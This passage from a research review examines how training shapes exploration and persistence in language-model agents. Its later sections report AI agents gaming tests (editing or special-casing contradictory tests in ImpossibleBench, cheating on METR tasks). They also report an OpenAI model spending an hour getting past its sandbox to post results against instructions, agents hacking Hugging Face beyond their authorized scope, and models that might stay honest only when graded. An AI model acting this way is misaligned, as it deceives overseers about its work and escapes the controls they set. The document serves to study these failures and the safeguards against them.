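the return still to come in attempt n + Γgₙ₊₁ + Γ²gₙ₊₂ + … ,

where Γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent can guess, which succeeds 30% of the time and reveals nothing if it fails, or can use its first attempt to look around, which fails but guarantees success on the second. Success pays 1.

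| Discount between attempts (Γ) | Guess on all three attempts | Look around first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

With these invented numbers, training favours looking around only if later attempts carry enough weight. In the experiments, a discount factor of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop, a simulated online shop, while 0.9 worked better on Minesweeper.

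The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, and gave LaMer and ordinary reinforcement learning the same number of attempts per weight update. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary method they tried.

| Environment | Ordinary training: solved in one attempt | Within three | LaMer: solved in one attempt | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
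| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, where information is hidden, LaMer did worse than a differently trained model on the first attempt and better by the third. This would be expected if LaMer gave up early success for information, which AdA showed no sign of doing, but the comparison doesn't test this directly because the two models were trained differently. A direct test would tell the same agent that it had one attempt in some games and three in others, then check whether its first attempt changed, as Bauer and colleagues did with AdA.

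A rising success rate over repeated attempts also does not prove that the agent learned from its failures. An agent with an independent 44.1% chance of solving a Minesweeper board on each attempt would solve about 83% of boards within three attempts. LaMer's 74.4% is below that, so chance variation between attempts could account for the rise. Boards differ in difficulty, so repeated guessing would help less than this calculation assumes, but the success rates alone are not enough to distinguish varied guessing from learning.

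Changes to the agent's memory give better evidence. LaMer solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it kept only the record of its earlier attempts, and 56.4% when it kept only its written reflections. The same change raised success on Minesweeper from 69.5% to 80.5% and on Webshop from 89.3% to 92.8%. What the agent carried over therefore affected its later success, though no condition tested an agent that carried over nothing.

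Gains on Sokoban cannot come from uncovering hidden information, because the player can see the whole puzzle. They more likely come from the agent revising a plan that failed, which is closer to persistence than to gathering information.

The researchers tested performance on unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. They trained on four kinds of chore, including heating an object and putting it somewhere, and held out two others. On chores that required cooling an object, the untrained model succeeded 42.8% of the time, the model with ordinary training 58.1% and LaMer 81.0%. On chores with two objects to put away, the figures were 21.2%, 36.0% and 50.2%. Cooling and heating are very similar chores, much more alike than Wordle and a bandit. The researchers limit their claim to harder versions of the same environment and to relatively similar domains.

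### How many environments?

Neither Tajwar and colleagues nor the LaMer team measured how transfer changes with the number of training environments, though Tajwar and colleagues suggest that more groups of games would help. The experiment in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to the Procgen work on training levels, but it uses puzzles that the model answers in a single reply.

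Each of their 400 environments is a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a path that visits every point of a network once, and checks the answers. The model had to work out the answers without running code. The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing, with 50 problems from each, and trained on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each set contained all the smaller ones, and the rest of the training stayed the same. For all four starting models, training on larger sets led to higher accuracy on the test environments.

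A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the smallest set, multiplication alone, did not lack data. Over 400 updates of 128 problems each, a model trained on that set worked on 51,200 problems, while a model trained on 256 environments worked on about 200 problems of each kind. The results suggest that these models improved more on unfamiliar puzzles when they trained on many kinds of problems.

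The resemblance to Procgen is only partial. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels in one game and found how many it took to close the gap between training levels and new ones. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of kinds of puzzle and tested on other kinds, which is a harder form of transfer. The largest of their four training sets gave the best results, so it is unclear at what size the benefit would end. They also plotted accuracy on held-out environments but not on the training environments, so their generalization gap cannot be compared with Procgen's.

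The experiment also does not fully separate the number of environments from their content. The single environment was multiplication, and a logic puzzle in its place might have transferred better or worse. A larger set is also more likely to include a puzzle that closely resembles a test puzzle. For example, the held-out environments included SkyscraperPuzzle, CountdownClose and SubsetSumSequence, and the set of 256 included SkyscraperSumPuzzle, CountdownEqual and SubsetSum. This coverage is a real benefit of breadth, but the model can gain from it without learning anything general.

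The team also tested whether puzzle training helps outside the puzzles. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights whose scores had stopped improving on a large mixed set of problems, and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continued training on the original problems raised it by only 0.49 points, with more than three times as much computing. This shows that puzzle training can improve other kinds of reasoning, but the gain may not come from breadth alone. The new training also differed from the old in other ways, including a separate difficulty setting for each environment that rose as the model improved. In another test with 256 environments, this adjustment beat a fixed range of difficulties, so choosing suitable tasks still matters for pretrained models.

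Other studies vary the number of training environments in which agents use software tools over many steps. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes training with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments, each a database with tools for reading and changing it. The average score on four groups of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. The score on one group, web search, rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average gain.

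The flattening in *Agent-World* looks like the later part of a Procgen curve, but the scores levelled off far below the maximum, so it does not mean that the agents had mastered new tasks. Before any reinforcement learning, the agents imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a different, in-house model. As with Gato, some of what they learned could be a copy of that model's habits. Unless the number of training tasks stayed the same as environments were added, the curve also mixes the effect of variety with the effect of more data.

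*EnvFactory* (2026) trained agents on 50, 75 or 85 environments, and scores on tasks requiring several rounds of tool use rose with each increase for three model sizes. The paper describes diminishing returns because the last increase brought a smaller gain. But that increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the one before, so its gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally.

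A further comparison, in *CompoWorld* (2026), suggests that the number of environments matters less than what they contain. One model trained on 1,000 recorded attempts from separate environments, and another on 1,000 from environments combined into larger ones. The number of environments was the same for both. The model trained on combined environments scored 33.33 on a test of workplace automation, against 12.83 for the other, and 17.53 on a banking test, against 9.62. Training on separate environments slightly lowered scores on two of the four tests compared with no extra training. Both models learned by imitation alone, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

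*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The team treats the number of environments as a separate way to scale up training. But the two sets also differed in subject matter and in whether the problems were real, so the comparison can't show how much the number of environments mattered.

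Like the comparison of AdA's task pools, these experiments on environment count measured scores. They did not measure whether agents experimented more as the number of environments grew.

### A new skill, or an old one used more often?

The bandit agents of 2016 started with random weights, so their exploration had to come from training. For language models, three pieces of evidence suggest that training mostly made existing behaviour more frequent. GPT-4 explored under one prompt before any such training. Tajwar and colleagues trained their model only on its own attempts. The LaMer team found that the untrained model's attempts at the same task varied most. Ordinary reinforcement learning made them much more alike, while LaMer kept more of the variety.

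However, variety is not the same as experimentation, since the untrained model made many different attempts but solved few tasks. In the LaMer experiments, it solved 9.8% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts when prompted to reflect after each failure, compared with 8.6% without reflection. After training, the choice of what to remember made a difference of 11 percentage points. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to write reflections it could use, at least in environments like those it trained on.

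The distinction between new and old skills is also less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a good strategy requires five sensible decisions, and the starting model makes each one 20% of the time. It completes the strategy about once in 3,000 attempts, so a researcher who samples 100 attempts will probably conclude that it can't. If training raises each decision to 60%, the model completes the strategy in about 8% of attempts. This looks like a new ability, even though the model could already make every decision involved.

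A direct test would compare three copies of one model: one with no extra training, one trained on a single environment, and one trained on many environments with the same total number of attempts. Each would play the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, described in words, with the informative arm in a different place each game. The prompt would explain what that arm reveals but would not suggest pulling it. Thousands of games with the untrained copy would show whether it ever gives up reward to get information, and the difference between the two trained copies would measure the effect of training on many environments instead of one.

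## 2025 to 2026: persistence in language-model agents and where it comes from

XLand's filter removed almost every impossible task, so its agents had little chance to learn when to stop. Several groups have since given language-model agents impossible tasks, where the right response is to stop and report that the task can't be done.

### Programming tasks with contradictory tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts two standard collections of programming tasks: LiveCodeBench, which contains contest-style problems, and SWE-bench, which contains bugs from real software projects. Both use automatic tests to check the agent's code. The team changed these tests to contradict the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. In the "one-off" version of each task,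 one expected answer is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible answers.

The instructions told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Any agent that passed must have broken the instructions, for instance by editing the test or writing a special case for the number 7. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

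The SWE-bench rates are somewhat uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the changed test file was broken. Some of these files would not run. Repairing such a file could look like cheating, but an agent that ignored it could not pass, so the errors could push the rates in either direction.

The cheating rate also doesn't measure persistence. It counts the agents that passed, not how many approaches each one tried, so an agent that submitted ten honest failures would count as well behaved even if it never reported the problem. Agents in the main experiment also couldn't leave early, because they had to use a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failed submission.

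Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the attempt by flagging the task for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Most of the cheating by these two models therefore depended on the lack of this option. The option changed Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate much less.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents similar problems with one faulty test, which they could report. Of the agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six teammates' honest submissions fail, compared with 0% when they saw no earlier submissions. Claude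 Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by taking tools away. They had three strong models try each task, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. A payment task, for example, would lose its payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. Human checkers examined 283 of them and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible.

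Before starting, each agent had to judge whether it could do the task and answer "STOP" if not. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks, the lowest rate among the nine models, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%, the highest.

Most of the agents counted in these rates probably did not keep trying, so the rates are weak evidence of persistence. Cheng and colleagues read 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model gave a final answer without using any of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorized the answer from public data. For each model, the published number of apparent completions equals the number of tasks on which it wrongly continued, so the 100 cases are probably representative of wrong continuations in general.

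Asking the agent for a decision at the start also doesn't test persistence, since the agent has not yet failed at anything. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) includes "trap" tasks, where the input looks usable and the agent discovers the obstacle only while working. These tasks resemble the walled version of Breakout with the gap out of sight.

### Long tasks and internal use

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, met the problem of cheating when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these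 attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The spread between them still shows that the model often passed the longest tasks by cheating, where honest success is hardest. Under the standard scoring, an agent that cheats gets the same result as one that stops and admits defeat, so the time horizon cannot show whether a model knows when to stop. METR adds that prompt wording may affect how often models cheat.

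Other models have behaved similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects reports of this behaviour, including METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early set of tasks called MirrorCode.

The clearest description of a change in persistence comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes a model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods, and which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the restricted computer environment in which they worked. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

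In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and posted them to GitHub. The conflicting instructions may explain why it chose GitHub, but not why it kept trying for an hour after the sandbox had blocked it. Earlier models gave up on that step. OpenAI published examples without rates, so how often the model behaved like this is unknown.

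METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents went much further beyond their authorized scope by spending several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Where the persistence could come from

The most direct explanation for persistence is that training rewards finishing. Suppose a training task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for anything else, and another attempt has a 2% chance of passing by any means. Stopping gives a reward of 0 and trying again gives 0.02 on average, so training favours trying again unless attempts are penalised.

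*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something the designers did not intend. In one setting, the agent had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty and the checker looked only at the format of the answer, so the agent could cheat by inventing a summary. In every pair, the trained model cheated more often than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

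Part of this increase may come from greater ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning, so that pair probably understates the effect.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, came closer to the cause by changing what a model believed about its rewards. They trained two copies of the same OpenAI model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise. If, for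 example, the first copy broke the promise in 70% of attempts and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

Early in the model's reinforcement learning, its belief about what the grader rewarded had little effect on whether it admitted failure. Late in the training, the effect was large. The model had received no safety training, so the result does not show how released models behave. The experiment also concerns promises and honesty, not the number of attempts an agent makes.

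Training on too few tasks where the best choice is to stop would have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving any possible task on each attempt, and has just failed five times. If 10% of its training tasks were impossible, it should estimate a 78% chance that this one is too. If 1% were impossible, the estimate should be 24%. If none were, it should be zero, and a sixth attempt would look as promising as the first. SIMA 2's designers kept only tasks that a person could complete, but the developers of the most capable models rarely say how many of their training tasks are impossible.

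Models may also learn persistence from human text, since people write about refusing to give up as well as about admitting defeat. Pretraining may explain part of the cheating the open models did before reinforcement learning, but not the increase afterwards, because both models in a pair share the same pretraining. Later training can also teach persistence without difficult tasks. The largest Llama 3.1 model wrongly continued more often than a smaller one, and tended to offer alternatives and partial answers instead of stopping. Cheng and colleagues connect this to training that rewards engagement over refusal. In the Qwen family, larger models stopped more often, so size alone does not explain the difference.

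Instructions are the explanation for persistence with the best experimental support, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the weights. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Only the strictest prompt told the model to stop if a test was wrong, and the loosest told it to pass all the tests. But o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt. Instructions can bring out the behaviour or suppress it, and training seems to determine how strongly a model responds to them.

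The evidence that persistence comes from the breadth of training is the weakest. The experiments that varied the number of training environments, such as those of Zeng and colleagues, measured scores, not what agents did after failing. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested had trained largely on mathematics and programming, yet their cheating also increased in other settings. This is evidence that a habit can spread from fairly narrow training, though it does not rule out a further effect of variety. OpenAI's earlier models had presumably also trained on many kinds of task, yet they stopped rather than persisting. OpenAI connects the new behaviour with training for long-running work, which may matter more than the number of environments.

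These explanations can all be true at once. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models seek to appear successful. On this view, much of the behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations that did well in training rather than one coherent goal. Retrying, special-casing a test and hiding a failure could then have different causes, and an experiment on one would not establish what causes the others.

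### Experiments that could separate the causes

An experimenter could take several copies of one model, change one thing in each, and give them all the kind of persistence test used in the walled Breakout, with a mix of solvable and impossible tasks.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for finishing | pay for accurate reports of failure as well as for success | the agent stops sooner on impossible tasks |
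| Few tasks where stopping is best | add impossible tasks, with the same payment rule | the agent stops sooner as their share rises |
| Human text | test the model before any reinforcement learning | it already makes many varied attempts |
| Instructions | give the same weights neutral and insistent prompts | the number of attempts changes with the wording |
| Breadth | train on 1, 16 or 256 environments, with equal practice and the same share of impossible tasks | the number of varied attempts rises with the number of environments |

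Outsiders can run only the prompt experiment on the leading commercial models, because the others require the developer's training tasks, rewards and intermediate versions of the model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say that, without access to the training environments, they cannot tell how much cheating spread from cheats rewarded in training and how much came from the general style of reasoning that training teaches. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Højmark and colleagues could do their study because OpenAI took part and supplied versions from several stages of training. Researchers could run all the experiments on smaller open models, but the results might not hold for models trained on week-long tasks.

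### Keeping the skill and limiting it

Users often want persistence. The OpenAI model that got round its sandbox had also solved an open mathematical problem through long effort. Averaged over the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

Better test conditions can reduce the harm from persistence while keeping most of the benefit. Letting agents flag a task for a person lowered their performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip any task they could not solve, invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which produced them 7% of the time. Cheng and colleagues had one model plan the work and another carry it out, and the best pair wrongly continued on only 2.6% of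 impossible tasks. A system that refused every task would score 0% on this measure, so readers also need the number of solvable tasks the pair refused.

OpenAI provides the most direct evidence that training can set limits. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training the long-running model to remember them kept it within its instructions for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI gives no figures for the training or the monitor, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

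Claude Opus 5.5 made a report 84 times out of 84, which shows that a capable model can stop reliably in at least one setting. The result does not show which part of its training was responsible. Vaid also cites another study, in which the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A low rate of cheating is also hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives a reason for this concern. A model that admits failure only because it believes the grader rewards honesty would pass a test that uses impossible tasks, but might keep trying instead of admitting failure when it believed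 nobody was grading.
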